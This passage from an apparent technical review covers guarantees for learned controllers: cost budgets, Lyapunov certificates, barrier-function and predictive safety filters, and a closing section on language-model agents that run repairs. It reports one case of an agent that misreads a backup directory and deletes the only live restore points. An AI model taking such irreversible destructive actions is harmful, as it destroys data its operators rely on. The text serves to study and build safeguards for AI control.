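Wagner and colleagues counted the episodes with no violations. They trained eleven methods, all with a budget of zero except their own, SB-TRPO, which has no budget setting. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in one step, which leaves room to also improve the reward. The table shows the four hardest tasks.

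| Task | SB-TRPO | Lagrangian method (PPO) | Highest of the eleven | Reward of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, pushing a box | 79% | 59% | 84% | −0.57 |
| Car, pushing a box | 71% | 65% | 93% | −1.4 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 68% | 47% | 88% | −2.5 |
| Car, reaching goals | 66% | 45% | 89% | −2.1 |

On each task, the method with the most violation-free episodes earned a negative reward, so it avoided hazards largely by failing at the task. At least 7% of its episodes still contained a violation. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment and assume that training happens where violations do no harm.

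That assumption matters because final scores don't show what happened during training. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how far four methods exceeded the budget throughout training in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark with similar tasks. On a task in which a humanoid runs under a speed limit, all four finished within budget, but three had exceeded it during training, one of them by more than the full budget on average. On two navigation tasks, every method exceeded the budget noticeably, because the agent has to discover which actions are unsafe before it can avoid them. A remediation loop that learns on the live service may cause an outage each time it makes such a discovery.

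### A cost allowance for each state

Chow and colleagues proposed a way to keep every version within budget. They start from a baseline policy that already meets the limit, which for a remediation loop could be the existing hand-written rule. They then construct a function L(x) ≥ 0 that gives each state an allowance for future cost. The allowance at the starting state x₀ is at most d, and a new policy π is acceptable if, in every state x,

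c(x) + E_π[ L(x′) ] ≤ L(x),

where x′ is the next state. The cost incurred now, plus the expected allowance afterwards, must not exceed the current allowance. Adding up these inequalities along an episode cancels the intermediate allowances and leaves an expected total cost of at most L(x₀), and so at most d. A limit on the whole episode has become a separate condition on the action in each state. This L plays the part of a Lyapunov function, but it keeps account of cost instead of measuring distance from a goal.

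For example, suppose the budget is 0.1 outages per incident, and under the existing rule an incident lasts ten steps on average and causes an average of 0.04 outages. Spreading the unused 0.06 evenly gives 0.006 per step. L(x) is the number of outages expected from x onwards under the existing rule, plus 0.006 for each expected remaining step. In any state, the new controller may choose an action that adds at most 0.006 expected outages relative to the existing rule, provided the action doesn't prolong the incident. Prolonging the incident by one step uses up this whole allowance.

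After each update, the new policy becomes the baseline, and the algorithm recomputes L. Chow and colleagues prove that if one policy is within budget, the next one is too and performs at least as well on the main objective. The guarantee therefore covers every version, but it limits only an average, so a controller that causes ten outages on one day in a hundred can still satisfy it.

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid of 625 positions. A robot had to reach a destination while crossing at most five obstacles on average, and 5% of its moves went astray. With a known model, the version that the theorem covers stayed within this limit at every obstacle density tested. A Lagrangian method began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser. The researchers also trained neural networks without a model. In those runs, once the algorithm had found a safe policy, all later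 policies were safe, but this result depends on the networks' estimates being accurate. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) addresses continuous actions, which the original algorithms did not handle easily.

### Exploring inside the certified region

Berkenkamp and colleagues aim at asymptotic stability instead of a cost budget. Their algorithm learns about an unknown system, improves the policy and enlarges the certified region of attraction, and it does all this without leaving that region. The system is

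x(t+1) = h(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t)),

where h is a rough model that engineers already have and g is its unknown error.

To estimate g, Berkenkamp and colleagues use a *Gaussian process*. This statistical model gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every state and action, and the standard deviation is small near recorded data and larger elsewhere. Write μ(x, u) for the predicted next state, σ(x, u) for its uncertainty and f for the true system. The central assumption is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

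‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖ ≤ β σ(x, u)

for all states and actions, and after any number of measurements. The factor β sets the width of the error bound. Each round then has five steps:

1. **Bound the next value of V.** If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, its value after one step is at most V⁺(x, u) = V(μ(x, u)) + L_V β σ(x, u).
2. **Find the certified region.** The algorithm lays a grid over the states and looks for the largest c such that V⁺(x, π(x)) < V(x) − Mτ at every grid point with V(x) ≤ c. Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to the grid, and M limits how fast the change in V can vary between grid points.
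3. **Choose an experiment.** Among the states in the region and the actions with V⁺(x, u) ≤ c, it picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Even in the worst case that the error bound allows, the next state is still inside the region.
4. **Run it.** The current policy brings the system to the chosen state, the algorithm tries the chosen action once, and the current policy takes over again.
5. **Update.** The new measurement reduces σ, which lowers V⁺, so more states may pass the test in the next round. The algorithm also retrains the policy.

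Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm has three properties, which hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. Every certified region lies inside the true one, and no experiment takes the system out of the true region. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm has also explored at least as much as an ideal explorer given the same initial safe set and the next value of V to within a chosen accuracy. The theory uses one fixed V throughout, so the proof covers the learning process as well as the final policy.

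In the replica service, the certified region grows as engineers record recoveries from larger shortfalls. Under the limit on model error used earlier, if the records cover shortfalls up to r, a shortfall x is certain to shrink when 0.5x + 2(x − r) < x. Records up to 4 therefore certify a shortfall of 5. Engineers can then deliberately remove five replicas, record the recovery and repeat the calculation with r = 5, which certifies a shortfall of 6. Further rounds raise the certified shortfall to 7, 9, 11, 14, 18 and then 23.

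The service collapses at 21, where the limit on model error no longer holds. The last step therefore certifies states from which the service can't recover, and the next experiment could cause an outage, so exploration has to stop short of the overload point. Berkenkamp and colleagues also assume that the system changes gradually, and write that safe learning is generally impossible without such assumptions.

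The method also needs a policy that already stabilises the system near the goal, a suitable V, and measurements of the full state. The model has no continuing disturbances, but on a live service other replicas may fail during an experiment. The grid limits the method to a few variables. Finally, the system must be able to reach the states chosen for experiments. An operator can reach some of them by removing replicas at will, but can't easily create a particular pattern of user retries.

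The published experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. The rough model used too low a mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, during which the pendulum never fell, the certified region was much larger, and a neural policy brought the pendulum upright with smaller deviations than the initial policy did.

In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the theorem's error bounds were so wide that learning would have been slow. They acknowledge that the condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, rather than at all states together. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that probability is about 95%. The run without a fall is encouraging, but the joint guarantee doesn't apply to it.

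### Guarantees while the policy changes

Lale, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *KCRL*, developed a method that alternates between collecting data and redesigning the controller. The controller stays fixed while the loop runs for a set number of steps. The algorithm then refits its model and trains the next controller under a stability constraint. Their Lyapunov function,

V(x) = (x − F(x))ᵀ M (x − F(x)),

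measures how far the loop is about to move, so it is zero at an equilibrium. The matrix M weights the variables. If J(x) is the matrix of slopes of F at x, the constraint requires J(x)ᵀ M J(x) − M to be negative, with a margin, at every state. With one variable and M = 1, this means F′(x)² < 1, so that neighbouring states move closer together. The replica loop with K = 0.5 has a slope of 0.5 and passes easily, except at the jump into overload.

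Lale and colleagues prove that a controller satisfying the constraint in the fitted model also stabilises the true system, if the margin is large enough to cover the error in the fitted slopes. They enforce the constraint at a finite set of states with a Lagrangian method, and add a further margin for the states in between. This part of the proof assumes that training converges, which they do not prove for general nonlinear systems.

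Under further assumptions, the first redesigned controller is stable if the fitted model uses enough features and the loop has collected data for about as many steps as the number of features squared. If 1,000 features were enough, that would be a million steps, or 116 days for a loop that acts every ten seconds. The theorem assumes that the initial controller keeps the state bounded during that time while varying its actions enough to reveal the dynamics.

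They tested the method on voltage control, using only a simulation of a 56-node distribution grid in southern California with many solar panels. The simulation used real records of sunshine and demand at six-second intervals. A standard reinforcement-learning controller let the voltage at some nodes leave the permitted range of 11.4 to 12.6 kilovolts, while the constrained controller kept all of them within it.

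A more recent work sets out explicitly what such proofs leave open. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, study how the probability distribution of states evolves under a learned policy. They describe the distribution by parameters ω with target ω*, and one of their theorems guarantees that

W(ω(t+1)) − W(ω(t)) ≤ −s(‖ω(t) − ω*‖) + Δ.

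W is a Lyapunov function, s grows with the distance from the target, and Δ bounds the errors in the learned model and in the estimate of W. W is guaranteed to fall only where s exceeds Δ. In the replica loop with K = 0.5, V falls by 0.75x² per step, so with an error of up to 12, V would be guaranteed to fall only for shortfalls above 4. Shen and colleagues write that their certificates apply to a fixed learned policy, and that policy updates and exploration require additional analysis. They demonstrated the certificates on a simple linear system, but not on the policies they trained for a simulated running robot.

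This limit matters because a sequence of stable policies can be unstable. Suppose two services have backlogs a and b. Version A of a controller clears the first backlog and moves the second to the first service, where retries double it:

(a, b) → (2b, 0).

Version B does the reverse:

(a, b) → (0, 2a).

In one example with two services, either of two controller versions empties both backlogs within two steps when run alone. But if training switches versions at every step, a backlog of 1 on the second service becomes 2 on the first, then 4 on the second, then 8 on the first. Each version has its own Lyapunov function, but no single Lyapunov function decreases under both. The backlogs still clear if each version runs for at least two steps before the next switch.

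An operator who updates a policy on a live service needs more than a stability certificate for each version. One solution is to find a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every version. Another is to wait long enough between updates for the state to settle, and to check before switching that the state is in the next version's region of attraction.

### Policies that are stable in every version

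Instead of checking each new policy, designers can restrict training to a family of policies that share a Lyapunov function. For the replica loop without delay, let the controller restore φ(x) replicas, where φ is a neural network:

x(t+1) = x(t) − φ(x(t)).

If φ(0) = 0 and the slope of φ always lies between 0.1 and 1.9, then φ(x) lies between 0.1x and 1.9x for positive x, and the size of the shortfall falls by at least 10% at each step. V = x² is therefore a Lyapunov function for every network in the family, even if training changes the weights at every step.

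The slope limits are easy to build in. For positive x, a network can have the form

φ(x) = w₁x + w₂ max(0, x − b₂) + w₃ max(0, x − b₃) + …,

with non-negative weights and thresholds. Its slope starts at w₁ and rises as x passes each threshold, so it is enough to keep w₁ at 0.1 or more and the sum of the weights at 1.9 or less. A matching formula covers surpluses. The training algorithm rescales the weights after each update, and no verifier is needed. The restriction has a price: this form can correct large shortfalls more aggressively than small ones but not the reverse, although other forms with the same slope limits could do both.

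#### Grid voltage

Voltage control is the most developed use of this idea. Devices at each node, such as the inverters of solar panels, can raise or lower the local voltage by changing the reactive power they inject, but each change also affects the voltage at other nodes. Let z be the vector of voltage deviations. In a linear approximation,

z(t+1) = z(t) − X φ(z(t)),

where each node applies its own function φᵢ to its own deviation zᵢ. The matrix X describes how injections at one node change voltages at the others. It is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that zᵀXz > 0 for every nonzero z.

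Take V(z) = zᵀX⁻¹z. Suppose that every φᵢ is zero at zero and increasing, with a slope of at most k, and let Λ be the largest eigenvalue of X. Then the change in V over one step is

−2 zᵀφ(z) + φ(z)ᵀ X φ(z) ≤ −(2 − kΛ) zᵀφ(z).

This is negative at every nonzero z if k < 2/Λ. For a single node with X = 1 and φ(z) = Kz, the left side is −K(2 − K)z², as in the first Lyapunov proof for the replica loop. V depends only on the grid, so training the networks does not change it. If the slopes also have a positive minimum, all the nodes can keep training their own controllers at the same time.

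*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) describes neural controllers that meet such slope limits by construction and learn from measurements at their own node. In its case studies, they outperformed both linear controllers and neural controllers without the constraint. Limiting each controller to one input is stricter than necessary when nodes can communicate. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) replaces the condition on each controller with a weaker condition on the group, which lets nodes that can exchange measurements coordinate.

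These proofs rely on X being symmetric and positive definite, which follows from the physics of power lines. Cloud services have no equivalent physical law. Adding web servers may slow down a shared database, while adding database capacity speeds up the web servers, so the effects in the two directions can have opposite signs. Engineers would have to measure these effects before choosing slope limits. Data centre cooling, which also obeys physical laws, is a candidate closer to computing, and *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) cites a Lyapunov-based method for it.

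#### Grid frequency

A similar argument applies to frequency, which rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. Let ωᵢ be the frequency deviation at node i and φᵢ(ωᵢ) the power that a learned controller there removes. After a disturbance, suppose the grid can settle at a common deviation ω*. In a standard model without losses in the lines, the energy stored in the rotating machines and the lines, measured relative to that equilibrium, changes at the rate

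−Σ (ωᵢ − ω*) [ Dᵢ (ωᵢ − ω*) + φᵢ(ωᵢ) − φᵢ(ω*) ],

where Dᵢ > 0 is the natural damping. If every φᵢ is increasing, no term in the sum is negative, so the energy can't rise. The controllers have to be increasing, and not merely correct in sign, because ω* may differ from zero.

The result is weaker for a controller that learns in operation, for two reasons. While supply and demand are out of balance, ω* depends on the controllers, so each update moves the equilibrium and changes the energy function. The argument also assumes that measurement and action are continuous and immediate, so it sets no upper limit on the slope. A controller that measures at intervals or acts late needs such a limit, as the replica loop does.

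#### Queue scheduling

For queues, designers can restrict the decision so that a drift condition holds whatever the learned component prefers. Suppose one server handles two queues and completes one request per step. In each step, a request joins each queue with probability 0.4. Always serving the longer queue is stable. With q₁ and q₂ requests waiting and V = ½(q₁² + q₂²), the average change in V is at most

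0.9 − 0.1(q₁ + q₂).

The first term comes from the randomness of single steps. The second arises because, weighted by queue length, serving the longer queue removes at least half a request per step, while arrivals add only 0.4.

Now let a learned scheduler choose either queue as long as their lengths differ by at most 50, and require it to serve the longer one otherwise. Serving the shorter queue makes the change in V larger by at most 50, so the bound becomes

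50.9 − 0.1(q₁ + q₂).

Whenever more than 519 requests are waiting, V falls by more than 1 per step on average. The Foster–Lyapunov condition therefore holds for every scheduler of this kind, even if training changes the scheduler at every step. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing the arrival rates, as long as the server can keep up with the total load.

This freedom weakens the guarantee. The first bound limits the long-run average number of waiting requests to 9, while the second limits it to 509. A good learned scheduler may do far better than 509, for example by serving urgent requests first while the queues are short, but the proof doesn't show that it will. Reducing the permitted difference tightens the bound but gives the scheduler less freedom.

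#### Congestion control

A congestion controller decides how fast a computer sends data, based on recent delays and losses. Designers of a learned controller can state rules that any sensible controller should follow, such as "if delay has been high for the last ten measurements, do not send faster". A neural-network verifier can check such a rule for every input in a given range, and training can penalize the controller wherever it breaks the rule.

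These rules concern single decisions, so they are much easier to verify than stability. The check needs only the network that makes the decision, with no model of the links, the other senders or the queues between them. It therefore proves little about the loop. A controller that cuts its rate by 0.1% at each step while delay is high obeys the rule, but if it started 20% above the link's capacity, it would need more than 180 steps to fall below capacity, and the queue would grow throughout.

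A controller can also obey a rule about direction and still be unstable. In the replica loop with a gain of 0.5 and a three-step delay, every decision is in the right direction for the measurement it uses, yet the swings keep growing. To rule this out, a stability proof has to include the delay and the network's response.

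## Filtering unsafe actions with barrier functions and predictive checks

An operator can also leave the learned controller as it is and check each action before it reaches the live system. A *safety filter* passes on a proposed action unchanged if it meets a safety condition, and otherwise replaces it. The proof then concerns the filter, so it holds for any controller, including one that nobody has analysed. Du and Chan put such a filter between a language model's output and its execution in a control loop.

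### The barrier condition

The filter needs a function h(x) that is zero or positive on the safe states and negative on all others. If a service needs at least 60 healthy replicas, h can be the number of healthy replicas minus 60. Requiring h ≥ 0 at the next step isn't always enough. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that a state can satisfy every limit and still lead to a violation that no action can prevent. A service with 65 healthy replicas is in such a state if an update that nobody can stop is about to take down ten of them, so h has to count those ten as already lost.

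The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall. In continuous time, suppose the state changes at the rate ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The rate of change of h is then ḣ = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), and the condition is

ḣ ≥ −a h(x),

where a is a positive constant. Far from the limit h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and at the limit not at all. To see that this keeps h from becoming negative, multiply h by eᵃᵗ. The product changes at the rate eᵃᵗ(ḣ + a h), which is never negative, so h(t) ≥ e⁻ᵃᵗ h(0). Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed barrier conditions of this kind with cars in mind.

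In discrete time the condition is

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − κ) h(x(t)),

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining margin that the loop may use up in one step. Applying the condition repeatedly gives h(x(t)) ≥ (1 − κ)ᵗ h(x(0)), which is never negative if the loop starts in a safe state. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025) give this short proof in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*.

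A function h is a *control barrier function* only if every safe state has at least one available action that meets the condition. In continuous time this usually holds if actions have no size limit and always affect h, but in discrete time it is much harder to achieve. *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) criticises many works on predictive control for using functions that lack this property as discrete-time barrier functions, which invalidates their safety guarantees.

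The filter then looks for the permitted action closest to the one the learned controller proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − κ) h(x),

where f(x, u) is now the next state. Suppose a service has small replicas and large ones, each large one counts as two, and the condition permits removing capacity worth 10. If the controller proposes removing 8 small and 6 large replicas, worth 20 in total, the closest permitted action removes 6 small and 2 large. In continuous time the condition is linear in u, so the search is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. The method does need a distance between actions, which commands lack, so for commands a shield that lists the permitted actions is more natural.

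The safety proof uses only the model, the barrier function h and the fact that every applied action meets its condition. An operator can therefore retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the proof, whereas a Lyapunov certificate for the whole loop would have to be checked again. How well the service runs inside the safe set still depends on the controller.

### Removing replicas from a service

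Suppose 6,000 requests arrive per second at night, so 60 of the 100 replicas are enough. A learned controller takes replicas out of service when it suspects a fault. Let h be the number of healthy replicas minus 60, and set κ to 0.25, so that

h(t+1) ≥ 0.75 h(t).

At 100 healthy replicas, h is 40 and may fall no lower than 30, so the filter permits at most 10 removals. If the controller proposes 30 removals, the filter reduces this to 10, while a proposal of 4 passes unchanged. If each cycle removes the maximum, the filter permits 7 removals in the second cycle and 5 in the third. AWS added a similar safeguard to one of its tools after an outage.

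The table shows a controller that always requests more removals than the filter permits. The last column shows the result if the health check counts 15 broken replicas as healthy.

| Cycle | Healthy replicas reported | h | Removals permitted | Truly healthy if the check overcounts by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 85 |
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 7 | 75 |
| 2 | 83 | 23 | 5 | 68 |
| 3 | 78 | 18 | 4 | 63 |
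| 4 | 74 | 14 | 3 | 59 |
| 11 | 63 | 3 | 0 | 48 |

With a correct count, removals stop at 63 replicas, because one more would lower h from 3 to 2, and the rule requires at least 2.25. With the faulty count, if every removal hits a working replica, the service drops below its minimum in cycle 4 while the filter still calculates a margin of 14. By cycle 11, each of the 48 working replicas receives 125 requests per second and can answer only 100. The proof's algebra is correct, but it applies to the reported state. If engineers know that the count is never more than 15 too high, they can subtract 15 from h. The filter then permits only 6 removals at first instead of 10, even when the count is right.

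Replicas also fail on their own. If up to 5 may fail per cycle, the filter can permit at most 0.25h − 5 removals, so that the rule holds even in the worst case. That is 5 removals at 100 healthy replicas and none at 80. Below 80, five failures would break the rule even if the controller removed nothing, so the filter has to start replacements. At the minimum of 60 healthy replicas, it needs five replacements that are ready by the next cycle. If the infrastructure can supply only three, no available action satisfies the rule once fewer than 68 replicas are healthy. A looser rule would only postpone the problem, because the service can lose two more replicas per cycle than it gains. For that service, h is not a control barrier function, and no filter can guarantee the minimum for as long as failures continue at that rate.

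The rule degrades gradually if engineers leave the failures out of the model but the filter can start enough replacements. With at most W unexpected failures per cycle, h(t+1) ≥ 0.75 h(t) − W, and therefore

h(t) ≥ 0.75ᵗ h(0) − 4W.

With five failures per cycle, the healthy count cannot fall below 40. This bound resembles input-to-state stability, with the safe set in place of the goal. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analyses the effect of errors in a system's equations.

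The choice of κ also affects how early the filter intervenes. With κ = 1, the filter would let the controller remove 40 replicas at once and intervene only at the limit, as many older filters do. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) describe a filter for linear systems with a single setting for how early it intervenes. They prove that, under bounded disturbances, the system stays within its limits and returns to the filter's safe set after leaving it.

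### Limited actions, late effects and gaps between measurements

In the replica example, finding h was easy, but the limit on replacements caused difficulty, as is typical. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) names limits on the available actions as the main difficulty in constructing barrier functions for nonlinear systems. For linear systems with linear safety limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where the safety condition can be met within the action limits. A certifier should ask for such a test, because a filter is most likely to run out of permitted actions in an emergency.

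A filter can also fail when actions take effect late. Suppose each replica finishes its current requests before shutting down, so a removal takes effect three cycles later than the filter's model predicts. The healthy count stays at 100 for the first four cycles, and the filter permits 10 removals in each. It approves 54 removals before it stops, leaving the service with 46 healthy replicas instead of 63. If the filter subtracts outstanding removals from the count, it permits the safe sequence of 10, 7, 5 and so on.

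Engineers don't always know the delay before an action takes effect. Paredes Salazar and colleagues therefore apply the barrier condition several steps ahead, assuming that the action stays constant until then. They simulated a moving object with limits on its speed and position, whose actions took effect one step later than the model assumed. The object broke the limits when the filter checked one step ahead, but stayed within them when it checked three steps ahead. On a simulated two-rotor aircraft, 8 steps were too few, but 20 for horizontal motion and 80 for vertical motion were enough. The proof assumes that the filter holds each action for the whole look-ahead period, but the simulated filter chose a new one at every step, so the proof does not cover these results.

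Another weakness of a filter based on the continuous-time condition is that it holds each action until the next measurement, and the condition may fail in between. If ḣ can change at a rate of at most M, h may fall over Δt seconds by up to ½M(Δt)² more than its initial rate implies. If h is the free space in a queue and the arrival rate can rise by up to 50 requests per second every second, a loop that measures every ten seconds needs 2,500 spare places to cover this extra drop, while one that measures every second needs 25.

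*Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) builds this margin into the filter. In simulation, a wheeled robot had to avoid a round obstacle and reach a target area within five seconds, choosing a new action every 0.1 seconds. With an ordinary barrier condition, the robot crossed the obstacle's edge when it started out heading straight for the obstacle or 15 degrees to the side. With the extra margin, it stayed outside, but from all four starting angles the filter reached a point where no action met every condition. A third version let the filter lower the barrier value required at the next step, though never below zero, and the robot reached the target safely from every angle tested. This change makes conflicts less likely, but the filter can still fail when meeting the conditions would require an action the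 motors can't perform.

### Learned barrier functions

When engineers can't find h by hand, they can train a neural network as h and verify it afterwards, as with Lyapunov functions. Verification is harder here because the verifier must show that every safe state has an available action that meets the condition. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) extends bound propagation to this problem by including the actions in the calculation. On its benchmarks, the method outperformed satisfiability solvers and handled much larger networks.

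Cao and colleagues verify the simpler property that one particular policy keeps the system in the safe set. In every safe state, the verified policy supplies an action that leads to another safe state, so it can serve as the fallback controller whenever the filter rejects a proposed action.

Learning can also make the filter faster. Wabersich and colleagues train an approximation of their filter for systems with very little time per decision, but their safety guarantee applies only to the exact calculation. A certifier therefore needs to know which version runs in production.

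### Checking that a safe backup plan exists

A *predictive safety filter* doesn't need a barrier function for the whole safe set. It needs a model, a small *terminal set* of states and a simple controller that keeps the system in that set. For each proposed action, it searches for a plan of T steps that begins with an action as close as possible to the proposal:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖² subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), every state and action within its limits, and x_T in the terminal set.

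The filter applies the first action of the plan and stores the rest. If the model is exact, the stored actions followed by one action from the simple controller form a valid plan at the next step, so the search always has a solution. If the search fails anyway, the filter can follow the stored plan. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) describes this mechanism for linear systems with uncertain dynamics, and *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) develops it for nonlinear systems.

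In the replica service, suppose a restarted replica is missing from three counts and then returns. Up to two others may fail per cycle, and they return in the same way. If the controller restarts 34 of 100 replicas at once, at least 64, 62 and 60 are healthy at the next three counts, and at least 94 are healthy from the fourth onwards. The ordinary restart loop can keep the service at 94 or more, so those states can serve as the terminal set, and the predictive filter permits all 34 restarts at once. The barrier rule, which does not account for returning replicas, permits only 8 after allowing for two failures.

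This larger permission depends on the restarts working. If the stored software image is corrupt and no replica comes back, only 58 replicas may be healthy at the fourth count, and the stored backup plan is useless because it relies on the same restarts. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. Their remedy is a second planning problem that penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, always has a solution, and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. It can steer the system back only if the available actions still have roughly the effects the model predicts, and a restart from a corrupt image does not.

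Schoellig and colleagues compare barrier-function filters and predictive filters with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which some sequence of actions avoids them.

| | Reachability analysis | Barrier function | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before deployment | Compute the largest safe set on a grid | Find h and prove that a permitted action always exists | Find a small terminal set and a controller for it |
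| Work at each step | Evaluate a stored function | Solve a one-step problem | Plan T steps ahead |
| Main difficulty | Cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables | Finding h for a nonlinear system, and h may cover only part of the largest safe set | Finishing the plan in time, especially for nonlinear systems |

A remediation loop that acts every ten seconds usually has enough time to plan. Predicting the service's behavior several steps ahead is harder, because model errors can accumulate over the plan.

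A variant called *model predictive shielding* needs less computation because it simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. It checks whether the system could follow the learned controller for one more step and then switch safely to the backup. A method called *gatekeeper* also checks later switching times and accepts the controller's action if at least one switching time is safe. It therefore accepts the action in every state where model predictive shielding does, as Kim and colleagues prove.

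One comparison tested model predictive shielding and gatekeeper against a barrier function built from the same backup policy. In a simulated corridor, a robot had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor passed through repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy was to retreat into a side pocket. The barrier filter left the controller's action unchanged in 28.8% of steps, model predictive shielding in 55.3% and gatekeeper in 87.5%. All three kept the robot safe, but with the barrier filter and model predictive shielding, it retreated every time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. These figures are averages over only five runs. In a highway simulation, every method completed the task, and the controller's action was unchanged in 60.8%, 67.5% and 100% of steps, respectively.

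Some repairs, such as a database migration, have the same structure as the corridor because they may be unsafe to abandon halfway but safe once complete. Model predictive shielding would block the migration at the first step, whereas gatekeeper could approve it. But gatekeeper requires a prediction of what the learned controller will do until the switch. Simulation can supply that prediction for a fixed, deterministic network, but a language-model agent may answer the same prompt differently each time. Relying on a prediction gives up part of the original advantage, which was that the safety proof holds whatever the controller does.

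### Safe but stuck

Like any safe-set guarantee, a barrier condition doesn't require improvement, so the filter can keep the service at 63 healthy replicas indefinitely. If the load rises to 8,000 requests per second in the morning, the service needs 80 replicas, but a filter whose minimum is still 60 won't require the extra replicas.

The obvious remedy is to add a Lyapunov condition that requires progress towards the goal. Ames and colleagues combined the two in one optimisation, which has the form

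minimise ‖u‖² + p δ² subject to V̇ ≤ −s(V) + δ and ḣ ≥ −a h,

where s is positive away from the goal and p is a penalty weight. The variable δ relaxes the stability condition when it conflicts with safety. Without δ, there may be no solution, but with it, the system may stop making progress.

*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gives an example in which a safety constraint leaves a system stuck away from its goal. A point that can move in any direction on a plane has to reach the origin, but a round obstacle with radius 1.5 and centre (0, 3) is in the way. The controller tries to reduce the Lyapunov function V = 3x₁² + ½x₂², which is about 10.1 at (0, 4.5), on the far side of the obstacle. The obstacle blocks the direct route down, and moving 0.5 sideways along its edge raises V to about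 10.5. The optimisation therefore chooses u = 0, and the point stays there. This equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and one trajectory ended there after starting well away from the obstacle, at (4, 4). With V = ½(x₁² + x₂²), the same sideways step would lower V from 10.1 to 9.9, and a small push would be enough to send the point around the obstacle.

Unwanted resting points also arise when the filter has no Lyapunov condition and the controller is stable by itself. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter to a controller that returns the system to its goal from every state. The new resting points all lie on the edge of the safe set, where the filter's correction exactly cancels the motion the controller would produce. Choosing a different h for the same safe set does not remove them. In one of the paper's examples, a stable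 unwanted resting point exists for every stabilising controller, so retraining would not help either. The filter can also cause endless cycles or deviations that grow without limit, although suitable tuning rules out the cycles in systems with two variables. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) reports that more unwanted resting points can appear when several barrier conditions apply at once.

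The resting points are solutions of an algebraic equation, so a certifier can look for them before deployment. Removing them may require changing the goal function V while the system runs. Reis and colleagues rotate V whenever the system nears a point where it could get stuck, and prove that no resting points remain on the edge of the safe set. Their proof assumes that h is convex and that the available actions can push the state in every direction, which few repair actions can do.

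A service can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose 62 replicas are healthy, but all of them run a release that slowly leaks memory and must be restarted one at a time. With a minimum of 60 and κ = 0.25, the filter blocks every restart, because taking out one replica would lower h from 2 to 1, and the rule requires at least 1.5. The controller proposes a restart in every cycle, the filter blocks it, and the leak continues until replicas fail. Starting two extra replicas first would raise h to 4, which is just enough to permit one restart at a time. A filter that picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one will not add these replicas, because doing nothing is closer to a restart than adding capacity is. The learned controller, or a planner above it, has to propose them.

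## Guarantees for language-model agents that run repairs

A language-model agent can plan ahead, which a barrier filter cannot do. For example, it can start extra replicas before it restarts the leaking ones. But it can also misread the logs and take a destructive action. The certificates described so far rarely apply directly to such an agent.

One obstacle is that the agent's state is its whole transcript, which contains the instructions and every command and reply so far. The agent chooses its next command from this text, so the condition of the service alone doesn't determine what happens next. And because the transcript only gets longer, the loop as a whole has no equilibrium to converge to.

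The agent acts by running commands, some of which are irreversible. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space on a database system. It finds a backup directory named "active", takes the name to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which were the only live restore points. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, but no later action can bring the restore points back. A useful guarantee for such actions limits the probability that the agent takes one before its task ends.

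Operators also replace the underlying model every few months, and each new model would need a new stability certificate for the whole loop.

*Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026) lists several attempts from 2026 to apply control theory to agents. The strongest guarantee on the list is a Lyapunov certificate, checked by the proof assistant Lean, for a cyber-defence agent that picks from a finite catalogue of deterministic tools. Other claims of stability are much weaker. Paul calls a controller stable if its average reward does not fall as it learns, but reward trended slightly downwards in three of the paper's four training runs. Each run lasted only 60 episodes, which is few for a controller with 729 possible settings.

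### The agent as a slow supervisor

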